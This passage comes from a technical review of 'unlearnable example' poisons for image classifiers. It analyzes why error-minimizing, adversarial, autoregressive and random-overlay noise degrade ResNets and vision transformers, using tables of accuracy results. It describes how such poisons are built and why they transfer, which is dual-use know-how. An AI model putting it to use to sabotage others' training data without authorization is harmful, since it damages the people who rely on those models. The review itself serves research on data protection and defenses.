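If separability helps poisons transfer, increasing it should make them transfer better. Ren, Xu and colleagues built on this idea in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which is mainly about transfer between training methods and datasets. They optimize the noise with a measure called the class-wise separability discriminant, which compares the spread of the noise within each class with the distance between classes. The poisoner can use it to push the noise into ten tight, well-separated clusters.

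In tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao, a linear model fitted 100% of the resulting images, and a ResNet-18 trained on them reached only 10.00% accuracy. But ordinary error-minimizing noise also lowered accuracy to 10.09%, so the test could not show an advantage from extra separability. The added structure may have made the noise easier to disrupt. When the victim added small perturbations computed to confuse a two-layer network, accuracy rose to 90.07% on this poison but only to 10.72% on error-minimizing noise.

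A method from 2025 tries to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data. A shortcut instead lowers the Bayes error of the training set, because a classifier can read the label from the noise. If a poison that made the classes overlap transferred well, an easily read pattern could not explain the transfer. But small perturbations may not be enough to make photographs of different classes overlap, so an approximate version of the method could still end up adding a pattern.

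### Can "simple for the victim" be tested?

Based on the autoregressive poison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggested that effective noise has to be simple, but not necessarily linearly separable. This could mean that the pattern must be simple for the victim's architecture. That would explain why noise that one small filter can detect harms convolutional networks, and it is consistent with a random overlay working on a ResNet-18 but failing on a VGG-19.

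The claim risks becoming circular. If the only evidence that a pattern is simple for a network is that the poison works on it, no result could count against the claim. The autoregressive poison avoids this problem, since its designers argued from the hand-built network that the noise should be easy to learn and then found that it worked. Its success against a vision transformer is less clear support, because they had designed the noise for convolutions and were surprised that it worked there too. A transformer's first layer could also compute these filters inside each patch, but that explanation came after the result.

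A fixed test of simplicity would be safer, and the two-layer network in the earlier table is close to one. It fitted 96.8% of the autoregressive images and at least 98.5% of those with the other four poisons, compared with 57.3% of clean images. Under stronger augmentation, with random resizing, colour changes and occasional greyscale, it did no better on error-minimizing images than on clean ones, and a ResNet-18 victim recovered to 75.62%. This result fits both the simple-pattern and surrogate-gradient explanations of transfer, because augmentation can also destroy fragile features.

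The two-layer network has two weaknesses as a general measure. First, it fitted only 78.9% of the *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* images, which a linear model had fitted perfectly. A two-layer network can represent essentially everything a linear one can, so the lower figure must come from how it was trained, and the test measures the training routine as well as the pattern. Second, it fitted 99.1% of the images with a random overlay, but some deep networks resist that overlay, and a single score for all architectures can't predict such differences.

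Researchers could test each architecture by training it on the noise alone, with the usual crops and flips, and recording how many steps it needs to classify new noise generated the same way. Before training any network on poisoned photographs, they would use these results to predict which networks each poison would harm most. If a VGG-19 learned the random overlay as quickly as a ResNet-18 did and still resisted the poison, that would be evidence against the claim.

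## Do networks learn the added pattern first, and instead of the image?

If a linear model can read a pattern from the noise, a victim network could learn that pattern too, but it might not. According to the simple-pattern explanation, the network learns the pattern first and then fails to learn the objects in the photographs. These claims need separate tests because only one might be true. A network might recognize objects for a few epochs and lose the ability once it finds the pattern, or it might find the pattern at once and still learn the objects.

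### Clean accuracy during training

The most direct evidence on timing is the victim network's accuracy on clean images after each epoch. With the synthetic separable poison of Yu and colleagues, this accuracy stays low throughout training, which suggests that the network learns the pattern almost immediately.

Two other poisons behave differently. In the 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on either the autoregressive poison or a fixed random overlay for each class reached its best clean accuracy early and then fell to chance. The simple-pattern explanation does not easily explain the overlay result. The overlay consists of only ten patterns, which a linear model separates perfectly, yet the network still learned something about the objects before it came to rely on the overlay.

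Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 CIFAR-10 poisons and recorded its highest and final clean accuracy. The highest accuracy is what a victim could get by stopping training at the right moment. With the 250-step adversarial poison, accuracy peaked at 57.30% at epoch 8 but was 8.15% at the end. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, it peaked at 33.77% and ended at 32.83%, so stopping early gained almost nothing.

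Their random overlays show that the timing can vary a great deal while the final damage hardly changes. Each overlay divides the image into regions and shifts each colour channel in each region by 8/255, up or down at random.

| Regions in the overlay | Highest clean accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 | 24.54% | 20.32% |
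| 64 | 33.21% | 13.00% |
| 128 | 44.26% | 12.22% |
| 1,024 (single pixels) | 66.58% | 11.64% |

From 4 regions upwards, final accuracy is always between 11% and 20%, but the highest accuracy rises from about 25% to 67% as the regions shrink to single pixels. All of these overlays have the same size limit, and a linear model can tell the ten patterns apart in each case, so neither property determines how soon the network finds the pattern. (The overlay with one region is a special case. It gives each class a uniform tint, and there are only eight possible tints for ten classes, so some classes must share one.)

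Learning speed here is measured by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. Nearly 85% of the poisons reached that point by epoch 10, and those that reached it sooner had lower peak accuracy, as gradient starvation predicts. The comparison also includes some attacks that hardly work as poisons, which probably makes the relation look stronger. Learning speed predicts final accuracy much less well, as the overlays show. It mainly predicts how much the victim learns about the objects before the pattern takes over.

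### Fooling a trained network is a different skill

The same study tested whether noise that fools trained networks also makes a good poison, which we would expect if transfer depended on shared features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied ten kinds of noise to the training images and counted how often four networks trained on clean data (a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet) misclassified the altered images. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each altered set.

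| Noise | Images misclassified by networks trained on clean data | Final accuracy after training on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random overlay, single pixels | 12% | 11.64% |
| Adversarial, 10 steps | 17% | 61.84% |
| Adversarial, 100 steps | 80% | 11.59% |
| Adversarial, 250 steps | 92% | 8.15% |
| Combined colour, shape and pixel attack | 91% | 80.00% |

The random overlay fools trained networks only about one time in eight, yet it ruins a network that trains on it. The combined attack fools trained networks as often as the 250-step noise does, but it is almost harmless as training data. So fooling other networks is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong poison.

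This doesn't rule out shared features as the reason adversarial poisons transfer. Among the ordinary adversarial attacks in the table, the ones that fooled more networks also resulted in lower final accuracy. The combined attack changes images in other ways, and its changes may vary too much within a class to predict the label. But a poison apparently needs changes that are consistent within a class, whether or not it contains features of other classes.

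### What gradients reveal about timing

In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared gradients to study when a network learns the added pattern. As a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights on a batch of clean images and on the poisoned versions of those images. They averaged the cosine similarity between the two gradients over each epoch. When the similarity is near 1, a training step on poisoned images also lowers the loss on clean ones, and when it is near 0, the step hardly changes that loss.

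| Poison | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 0.65 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic separable | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| NTGA | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.61 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Adversarial, targeted | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
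| Self-ensemble | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Autoregressive | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

In the first epoch, the gradients for the adversarial and autoregressive poisons are almost identical to those for clean images. With error-minimizing noise, the poisoned and clean gradients already point in slightly opposite directions. This fits the accuracy curves, where the victim learns about objects for a while under the first two poisons but mostly doesn't under error-minimizing noise.

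A network may have begun to learn the noise even when the similarity is 1.00. Before training, the similarity is only 0.62 to 0.73, although the network can't yet have learned to rely on any pattern, so the measure must also respond to something else. A correction that nearly all images share may dominate the average gradient of a batch, for example when the network predicts a few classes too often. A large shared correction would hide the first small steps towards learning the pattern.

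A similarity near zero is also ambiguous, because once a network fits the poisoned images, its gradient on them almost vanishes and the direction of the remainder may mean little. The measurements therefore support the claim that early epochs of training on adversarial and autoregressive poisons also help with clean images, but they can't show when the network starts to use the noise.

### What a poisoned network knows about objects

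A network with low clean accuracy may still have learned useful features that its last layer doesn't use or uses badly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested for this in 2023 with deep feature reweighting, a method other researchers had developed for networks that rely on misleading cues.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on poisoned data for 60 epochs and save a copy after each one.
2. Remove the last layer of a saved copy and freeze the rest, which now turns any image into a list of 512 numbers.
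3. Fit a new linear classifier to these numbers, using 5,000 clean images with their correct labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on clean test images, and report the best result among the saved copies.

The new classifier can recombine the frozen features but can't create new ones. Even random features carry some information about an image, so the fair comparison is with an untrained ResNet-18.

| Data the features come from | Best accuracy after reweighting |
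|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Adversarial | 69.99% |
| Random overlay, class-wise | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 57.12% |
| Four-region overlay, class-wise | 48.09% |
| One-pixel, class-wise | 47.70% |
| Synthetic separable | 43.31% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 41.02% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09% |

Error-minimizing noise almost completely prevents the network from learning about objects. The best of 60 saved copies of the network is less than four points better than random weights, so the network never learned much and then forgot it. The class-wise version of the noise leaves the network with features worse than random ones.

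The random overlay and the autoregressive poison also keep the network from using the objects, but only later in training. The network's features are best in the first epochs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that further training on the noise gradually corrupts them, until even a new classifier that uses them performs poorly. So the fall in clean accuracy isn't due only to a change in the last layer.

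With the adversarial poison, the features improve throughout training. The last saved copy of the network scores below chance, but it reaches nearly 70% accuracy with a new last layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which contains real features of other classes that the victim learns under the wrong labels. The new layer can correct those labels. Reweighting doesn't show whether the features come from the noise or from the visible objects, but Fowl and colleagues' experiment without cat photographs suggests that the victim learns from both.

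NTGA is harder to explain because the features networks learn from it also improve throughout training, even though its noise contains a large linear pattern. The network may learn the pattern and continue to learn about objects. NTGA was also the weakest poison in the same study, so there was probably more error left to learn from.

We can learn little from these results about what a victim would gain in practice. The 5,000 clean images are a tenth of CIFAR-10, and in the earlier tests with partly poisoned data, a network trained from scratch on only a clean tenth did about as well or better.

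Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue that all the poisoned networks learned something useful, because the new classifier's test loss was always lower than with random weights. The loss is a poor guide here. With class-wise error-minimizing noise, it fell from 2.379 to 2.037, but accuracy fell too. Giving every class equal probability yields a loss of about 2.303, so the classifier on random features must have been confidently wrong on many images. A less confident classifier would have a lower loss even without better features.

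### Moving the noise to other photographs

If the network has learned the pattern instead of the object, it should classify images by the pattern wherever the pattern appears. In an early test, Zhu, Yu and Gao shifted every pixel value of poisoned images by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, about sixteen times the noise limit. For five poisons, including error-minimizing noise, NTGA and the autoregressive poison, accuracy on held-out poisoned images stayed above 90%. But a uniform shift leaves the shapes in a photograph intact, and the noise still matched the object's class.

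Liu and colleagues separated the two. They took the noise $\delta_j$ made for one image, added it to a randomly chosen image $x_i$, and counted how often the victim gave the label that belonged to the noise:

$$\mathcal{D}_s=\{(x_i+\delta_j,\;y_j)\}$$

With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored the noise and recognized every object would score 10%, because the two labels match by chance one time in ten.

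On clean test images with moved noise, the victim's prediction matched the noise 99.5% of the time for the autoregressive poison, 96% for the linear-surrogate poison, and about 94% for the synthetic separable poison and 88% for NTGA. The photograph therefore hardly affects the prediction for these four poisons. Consistent with this, a network trained on the linear-surrogate poison is very uncertain about clean images and puts most of them into a few classes, such as cars, birds and trucks.

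Other poisons gave much lower figures. When the noise was moved, the victim followed it about 44% of the time for error-minimizing noise, 18% for robust error-minimizing noise and about 17% for targeted adversarial noise. These results are surprising because a linear model can classify all three kinds of noise perfectly without the photographs. The victim evidently doesn't use the noise the way the linear model does.

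The contrast is sharpest for error-minimizing noise. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's test, a victim classified 99.99% of unseen images correctly when each carried its own noise. The victim had therefore learned something that works on new photographs, but more than half of the effect disappears when the noise was made for a different photograph. The surrogate computes sample-wise noise for a particular image, and part of the signal may lie in how the two combine. Another photograph could also mask a faint pattern.

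For adversarial noise, the low figure is easier to explain if the victim has learned fragile features of other classes. Noise that pushes a photograph of a cat towards "frog" may not push a photograph of a truck the same way. The victim would then classify the truck by the truck's own fragile features. Since frogs in the training data carried truck features, the victim should call the truck a frog, whatever label the moved noise had. Liu and colleagues report only how often the prediction matched the noise. Counting which wrong labels the victim gave to each class of photograph would test this explanation.

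### Does poisoning make networks linear?

Liu and colleagues' more general explanation is linearization, the idea that poisons make deep networks behave more like linear models, which can't learn the features needed to recognize objects.

They measure linearity indirectly, through vulnerability to the fast gradient sign method, a single-step test-time attack. The attack computes the gradient of the loss at an image and changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A linear model's gradient stays accurate however far the image moves, but a strongly curved function's gradient soon changes, so a single step does less damage.

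A fully poisoned network has almost no clean accuracy left to lose, so Liu and colleagues compared networks trained on mixtures of clean and poisoned images with networks trained on clean images alone. When half the data carried the linear-surrogate poison, an attack with a step of 1/255 reduced accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%. The same attack reduced the comparison network's accuracy from 87.69% to 59.69%. Across eight poisons, the partly poisoned networks lost 38 to 54 points and the comparison networks lost 23 to 29, so the extra loss at this mixture is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. The extra loss is less consistent at lower proportions of poison. With 10% of the images carrying self-ensemble noise, the network lost 22 points and its clean counterpart lost 30.

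The vulnerability is real, but it need not come from linearity. Let $m(x)$ be the network's margin on an image, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. To first order, a step of size $\epsilon$ can change the prediction when

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1 > m(x)$$

where the norm adds up the absolute slopes for all pixel values. A network becomes easier to attack if its slopes get steeper or its margins smaller, even if the function is as curved as before. Any network that has learned to base its answers on changes of 8/255 must respond strongly to small changes in some directions. Both explanations of transfer predict this, since fragile features are also sensitive to small changes.

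Another measurement by Liu and colleagues supports this alternative. They computed how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its input in different directions. After the network was trained on their poison, the strongest response on clean test images rose slightly, from 69.03 to 72.76, and the weakest more than doubled, from 0.334 to 0.799. They describe this as greater sensitivity, meaning that the outputs change more steeply with the input.

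The ranking of the poisons is also hard to reconcile with linearization. At a step of 1/255 with half the data poisoned, the extra loss of accuracy was largest for the targeted adversarial poison (25.4 points) and the autoregressive poison (25.2), and smaller for the linear-surrogate poison (16.4) and the synthetic separable poison (14.3). But a linear model can't detect autoregressive noise, so a network that detects it must be computing something nonlinear. If the attack measured linearity well, the autoregressive poison should not rank near the top.

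Two other tests would address the hypothesis more directly. Researchers could compare one-step attacks with attacks that take many small steps, since the extra steps gain nothing against a linear model. They could also fit a linear classifier to the poisoned images and measure how much of the network's behaviour it explains, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for networks trained on clean data. Until someone does this, linearization remains a plausible explanation for some poisons, with only weak evidence that it applies to poisons in general.

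### Which poisons fit the simple-pattern account

The synthetic separable poison fits both claims, and the linear-surrogate poison probably does too, although nobody seems to have tested its features by reweighting. For random overlays and the autoregressive poison, only the second claim holds. The network learns about objects first, then loses most of what it learned when it starts relying on the pattern. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which networks always learn the easiest pattern first. But the late effect isn't evidence for shared features either, because these poisons contain no features from a trained surrogate. A poison seems to work as long as the network comes to rely on the pattern before training ends.

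Error-minimizing noise fits the simple-pattern explanation well in that networks learn the noise first and fail to learn the objects. It fits less well on whether the noise works independently of the photograph. This problem is greater for the robust variant, which neither explanation yet accounts for. NTGA fits in part, because the victim network follows the noise but also continues to learn about objects.

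Adversarial noise fits the simple-pattern explanation worst. The victim takes several epochs to be affected by the noise, and it ends up with features that are useful for recognizing real classes. When the noise is added to another photograph, the victim rarely classifies that photograph by the noise. Adversarial noise does contain a linear pattern, but there is little sign that victims rely on it. For this family, features shared between the surrogate and the victim explain the results better.

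## Where transfer to vision transformers trained from scratch weakens

Nearly all the victim models and deep surrogates so far have been convolutional networks. If poisons transfer through learned features, those made with a ResNet surrogate should weaken on a vision transformer, while those made without a surrogate should not. If they transfer through simple patterns, none should weaken much. In the best available comparison, two poisons weaken a lot, and only one of them uses a surrogate.

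### Ten poisons on the same two victims

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small ViT from scratch on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The ViT cuts each image into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

| Poison | ResNet-18 accuracy | ViT accuracy | Above-chance accuracy removed, ResNet-18 | Above-chance accuracy removed, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 84.99% | – | – |
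| Adversarial, targeted | 7.96% | 31.33% | 102% | 72% |
| Random overlay, class-wise | 10.03% | 29.66% | 100% | 74% |
| One-pixel, class-wise | 15.35% | 21.58% | 94% | 85% |
| Synthetic separable | 25.75% | 29.40% | 81% | 74% |
| Four-region overlay, class-wise | 10.32% | 15.00% | 100% | 93% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 17.13% | 96% | 90% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.86% | 28.24% | 80% | 76% |
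| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 25.39% | 83% | 79% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 12.19% | 95% | 97% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 32.67% | 64% | 70% |

The adversarial poison loses roughly 30 points of its effect on the ViT, and the random overlay loses 26. Six others lose 3 to 9 points, and two gain slightly. Results for a single recipe can differ by five points between studies, so most of these smaller changes mean little.

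The shared-features explanation predicts the adversarial result. Other convolutional networks don't resist this kind of poison in the same way. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), a targeted adversarial poison made with a ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of four other convolutional networks to between 8.9% and 12.1%.

The random overlay does not fit the surrogate-based explanation, because it involves no surrogate. It is also hard to reconcile with the simple-pattern explanation, because it is linearly separable but weakens much more than the autoregressive poison, which is not linearly separable.

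Removing linear patterns before training eliminates nearly all the remaining damage to the ViT from the random overlay, but not from the adversarial poison. With the orthogonal projection described earlier, the ViT's accuracy on the overlay rose from 29.66% to 73.05%, almost the 74.14% it reached on projected clean images, so the remaining damage comes from the overlay's linear pattern. On the adversarial poison, accuracy rose only to 41.49%. This result is less clear because the projection may have missed the noise.

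All of these figures come from one small ViT, which scored almost ten points below the ResNet-18 on clean data. Another ViT, or the same one trained better, might give a different ranking.

### The transformer keeps useful features

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their reweighting test on other architectures, including the ViT. The table gives the best accuracy for a selection of poisons.

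| Data the features come from | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Adversarial | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |
| Random overlay, class-wise | 66.79% | 72.08% | 62.19% | 55.58% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 60.53% |
| Synthetic separable | 43.31% | 40.86% | 58.22% | 50.95% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
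| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |

The ViT's features beat random weights by at least 7.5 points for all eleven poisons in the study, whereas GoogLeNet's were worse than random for five of them. (The paper gives the ViT exactly the same accuracy, 60.53%, for the autoregressive poison and for NTGA, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

Equally damaged networks can therefore have learned different things. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise left the ResNet-18 and the ViT with about 25% accuracy each, but the ViT's features were ten points more useful. The claim that a network learns the pattern instead of the image fits convolutional networks better than this transformer, possibly because the ViT takes longer to find the pattern and learns something about the objects first. Measuring its clean accuracy after each epoch would show whether this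 is true.

Better features don't explain which poisons weaken, though. Under the random overlay, the ViT retained more accuracy than the ResNet-18 but learned the least useful features of the four networks. Under the adversarial poison, its features were about as useful as the other networks'.

### A weaker learner may look more resistant

In their 2022 paper on the autoregressive poison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested a ViT with 4-by-4 patches. They limited all the noise to a length of 1, a tighter limit than most in the 2023 tests.

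| Poison | Accuracy of six convolutional networks | ViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, untargeted | 15–20% | 41.70% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 21–32% | 40.95% |
| Four-region overlay | 19–25% | 35.18% |
| Sixteen-region overlay | 13–24% | 25.49% |
| Random overlay | 10–87% | 74.47% |
| Autoregressive | 9–15% | 19.66% |

They conclude that poisons computed with a surrogate model transfer well between convolutional networks but poorly to the ViT. The table only partly supports this, because the four-region overlay, which needs no surrogate, also did less damage to the ViT than to any of the convolutional networks.

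The strength of the noise seems to matter more for the ViT than for the ResNet-18, so a poison that is strong enough for a ResNet may be too faint for a transformer, whatever its source. The autoregressive poison had the same length in both years and gave similar results on the ViT, 19.66% and 17.13%, which suggests that the two ViTs are comparable. With error-minimizing noise, the ViT's accuracy was 40.95% under the tight limit and 25.39% under the usual one, while the ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed, at 26.94% and 24.56%.

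Low clean accuracy may also make a network look resistant, even after adjusting for how much accuracy it had to lose. In the one-pixel experiments of Wu and colleagues, both poisons did less damage to LeNet-5 than to the two compact transformers. LeNet-5 is an old convolutional network and had the lowest clean accuracy in the study.

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested the synthetic separable poison on three datasets, which makes it possible to compare transformers with different clean accuracies. This poison has no surrogate, so a poor match between surrogate and victim can't affect the result. Chance accuracy is 10% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% for CIFAR-100.

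| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ViT | Above-chance accuracy removed, ResNet-18 | Above-chance accuracy removed, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66% | 72.34% | 96% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27% | 42.14% | 89% | 44% |
| SVHN | 96.05% | 95.81% | 103% | 95% |

On CIFAR-100, where the ViT learns poorly even from clean images, the poison loses half its effect. But on SVHN, where the ViT matches the ResNet-18 on clean data, the poison removes about as much of its accuracy as it does for a VGG-11 (96%) or a DenseNet-121 (97%). The weakening on CIFAR-100 therefore can't come from missing surrogate features, and much of it is probably due to the ViT's poor training.

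### Newer architectures and a poison that transfers fully

Cai and colleagues' own poison, FUSE, is designed to keep working when a victim filters out some of the image's frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. A small network generates the noise $\delta$, and at each training step the method deletes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image. In simplified form, the main loss is

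$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\left(f(T_k(x+\delta)),y\right)-H(\delta)$$

where $T_k$ deletes the band chosen at step $k$ and $f$ is the surrogate. The first term is small when the surrogate can still read the correct label from what remains. The entropy $H(\delta)$ is large when the energy of the noise is spread over many frequencies. Further terms tie the surrogate's predictions on the low frequencies to those on the high ones. FUSE is therefore a form of error-minimizing noise.

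Cai and colleagues compared it with four other poisons on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. GUE is based on modeling poisoning as a game between poisoner and victim, PUE is designed to provably limit what the victim can learn, and TUE is the *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* poison. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention between patches, and Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

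| Poison | Form | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin-T | ConvNeXt | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 17.90% | 24.37% | 24.22% | 15.39% | 11.71% |
| PUE | class-wise | 12.57% | 20.07% | 34.23% | 13.06% | 12.52% |
| TUE | sample-wise | 13.41% | 26.29% | 49.79% | 15.35% | 16.46% |
| GUE | sample-wise | 12.97% | 16.77% | 18.64% | 23.66% | 25.28% |
| FUSE | class-wise | 11.39% | 10.87% | 15.52% | 10.06% | 10.11% |

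These raw accuracies understate the difference between the ResNet-50 and the ViT. Elsewhere in the paper, the ViT's clean accuracy is 72.34%, which also suggests that it wasn't pretrained. Relative to that figure, error-minimizing noise removed 77% of the ViT's above-chance accuracy, compared with 91% for the ResNet-50. TUE removed 74% for the ViT and 96% for the ResNet-50. FUSE removed 99% and 98%, so poisons can transfer well to a ViT even when the surrogate is a ResNet. The paper gives no clean accuracies for Swin-T, ConvNeXt or MLP-Mixer, so their results can't be converted in this way.

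Transformers are not always the most resistant victim models. Swin-T and the ViT kept more accuracy than ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer under four of the poisons, but less under GUE. VGG-11, which isn't in the table, kept 29.30% accuracy under error-minimizing noise, more than either transformer.

Cai and colleagues also list the ViT as both a surrogate and a victim, and their results by architecture appear to pair each victim with its own kind of surrogate. With a ViT as surrogate, the victim ViT's accuracy fell from 26.29% to 15.29% under TUE and from 16.77% to 12.75% under GUE. The class-wise poisons gained little or nothing, and error-minimizing noise did worse, with accuracy at 29.68%. A matching surrogate may therefore help more when each image gets its own noise, which leaves more room for details specific to the surrogate.

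But two sample-wise poisons are weak evidence for this. The paper also reports the same accuracy, 26.29%, for TUE on both the ViT and VGG-11, so one of the entries may be wrong. If the VGG-11 figure is right, a matching surrogate helped nearly as much there, lowering accuracy to 17.45%, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

The comparison leaves out the adversarial poison and the random overlay, the two poisons that weakened most in the 2023 tests. It shows that a ResNet surrogate can produce noise that works on a ViT, but it doesn't explain why those two lose so much of their effect.

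### Do transformers ignore fine detail?

A common explanation for differences between the architectures is that transformers rely more on low frequencies. Attention averages information from many patches, which smooths out fine detail, while convolutional filters respond strongly to it. The random overlay changes independently from pixel to pixel, so most of its energy is in high frequencies, and a transformer might not detect it.

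The autoregressive poison is a problem for this explanation. JPEG compression destroys most of its effect on a ResNet-18, so the pattern depends on fine detail. Yet the poison still removes 90% of the ViT's above-chance accuracy.

Cai and colleagues' filtering experiments are a more direct test. They removed the high frequencies from poisoned images before training. If a transformer mostly used low frequencies, filtering should have barely changed its accuracy. But with the synthetic separable poison on CIFAR-10, the ViT's accuracy rose from 16.23% to 51.99%, compared with 66.16% for filtered clean images. The share of above-chance accuracy that the poison removed fell from 90% to 25% for the ViT and from 96% to 45% for the ResNet-18. The ViT therefore depended on the high frequencies in this noise at least as much as the ResNet did.

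The size of the effect is surprising because the noise consists of 8-by-8 blocks of colour, which are mostly low-frequency. If the blocks have independent values, about 92% of their energy passes a filter that keeps the lower half of the frequency range. Both victim models may have relied on the sharp edges between blocks. Photographs contain little energy at the high frequencies that make up these edges, so a faint edge stands out more than a faint patch of colour.

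With error-minimizing noise, by contrast, filtering barely changed the ViT's accuracy, from 29.68% to 29.63%, so the noise must affect the ViT through low frequencies. Transformers can evidently learn patterns at either high or low frequencies. They might still be less sensitive to high frequencies, but that alone can't explain which poisons weaken.

### Patches that don't move with the pattern

A ViT's first step, patch embedding, multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same weights. This is a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time instead of one pixel, and it can still detect the autoregressive pattern. Each rule spans a 3-by-3-pixel window, which fits into a 4-by-4 patch in four positions. The embedding can compute the rule's filter at all four, and a later nonlinear layer can check whether the responses are zero. Cropping doesn't interfere, because the rule holds everywhere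 in the noise.

The random overlay has no such rule. A convolutional filter that recognizes one 4-by-4 piece of the overlay responds to it wherever a crop moves it. In a ViT, the borders between patches stay where they are while the overlay moves beneath them. With the usual crops of up to four pixels, a given piece lines up with the patch borders along one axis for a quarter of the shifts on average. For both axes, the share is

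$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{1}{16}$$

At the other alignments, its pixels are in different places within a patch or split between patches. The ViT can learn these arrangements as separate patterns, but that takes more training. Coarser overlays should suffer less, since most patches then contain a single colour wherever the crop falls.

This matches the 2023 results fairly well, assuming the ViT was trained with ordinary crops. The random overlay weakened by 26 points, while the four-region overlay, the synthetic blocks and the autoregressive noise weakened by only 5 to 7. However, patches can't be the only obstacle, because in the 2022 tests a VGG-19 and an EfficientNet, which don't cut images into patches, resisted the overlay even more than the ViT did.

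Wu and colleagues tested two compact transformers, which allow a rough check of whether the way a transformer converts the image into tokens matters. CVT cuts the image into separate patches, while CCT first passes it through an ordinary convolution with overlapping windows. Their results differ by only about one point for both error-minimizing noise and the one-pixel poison, so the conversion method hardly matters for those poisons. A test on the random overlay would be more informative, because alignment should matter there.

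### Position, locality and training routine

Unlike a convolutional network, a ViT has to learn from the data to treat a local pattern the same way wherever it occurs, which is hard with only 50,000 images. It might therefore be slow to learn any poison made up of small local patterns. But a ViT also receives explicit information about each patch's position, so it should easily learn to use a pattern whose position indicates the class.

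Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added such a pattern to each training image: a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, in a different place for each class. They trained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and ViTs on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The gap in accuracy between test images with and without the square was largest for ViTs and smallest for convolutional networks, so transformers don't resist shortcuts in general.

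The gap also depends on how well each network could have learned the objects. If two networks relied on the square equally, the one worse at recognizing photographs would have the larger gap. Comparing each network with a copy trained on clean images would correct for this. The square is also much easier to see than a poison, and its position is the only clue to the class, which suits a ViT. So although the result contradicts the idea that transformers avoid simple patterns, it doesn't predict how they respond to faint noise.

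Suhail and Sethi also found that networks relied more on the square when trained with a higher learning rate. Some of the transformers' apparent resistance could therefore come from the training routine, which often differs between transformers and convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 and the transformers with the AdamW optimizer at 0.0005. The two rates aren't directly comparable.

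In their 2022 tests, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoided this difference by training every network with their ResNet-18 settings. That may handicap the ViT, since ResNet settings often work poorly for transformers. Cai and colleagues compared three optimizers and found almost no effect, with accuracies of 9.41%, 9.89% and 9.36%. But they made this comparison only for FUSE on a ResNet-18, where accuracy was already at chance and could hardly show a difference.

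### A hard victim or the wrong features?

For most poisons, the results favour the simple-pattern explanation. Noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate, the autoregressive recipe and coarse random overlays all do nearly as much damage to the 2023 ViT as to a ResNet-18. Differences in training and clean accuracy could account for most of the remaining gaps. But the explanation must also allow for architecture, because a pattern that a linear model learns easily from fixed pixels can be harder for a ViT to learn when crops shift it.

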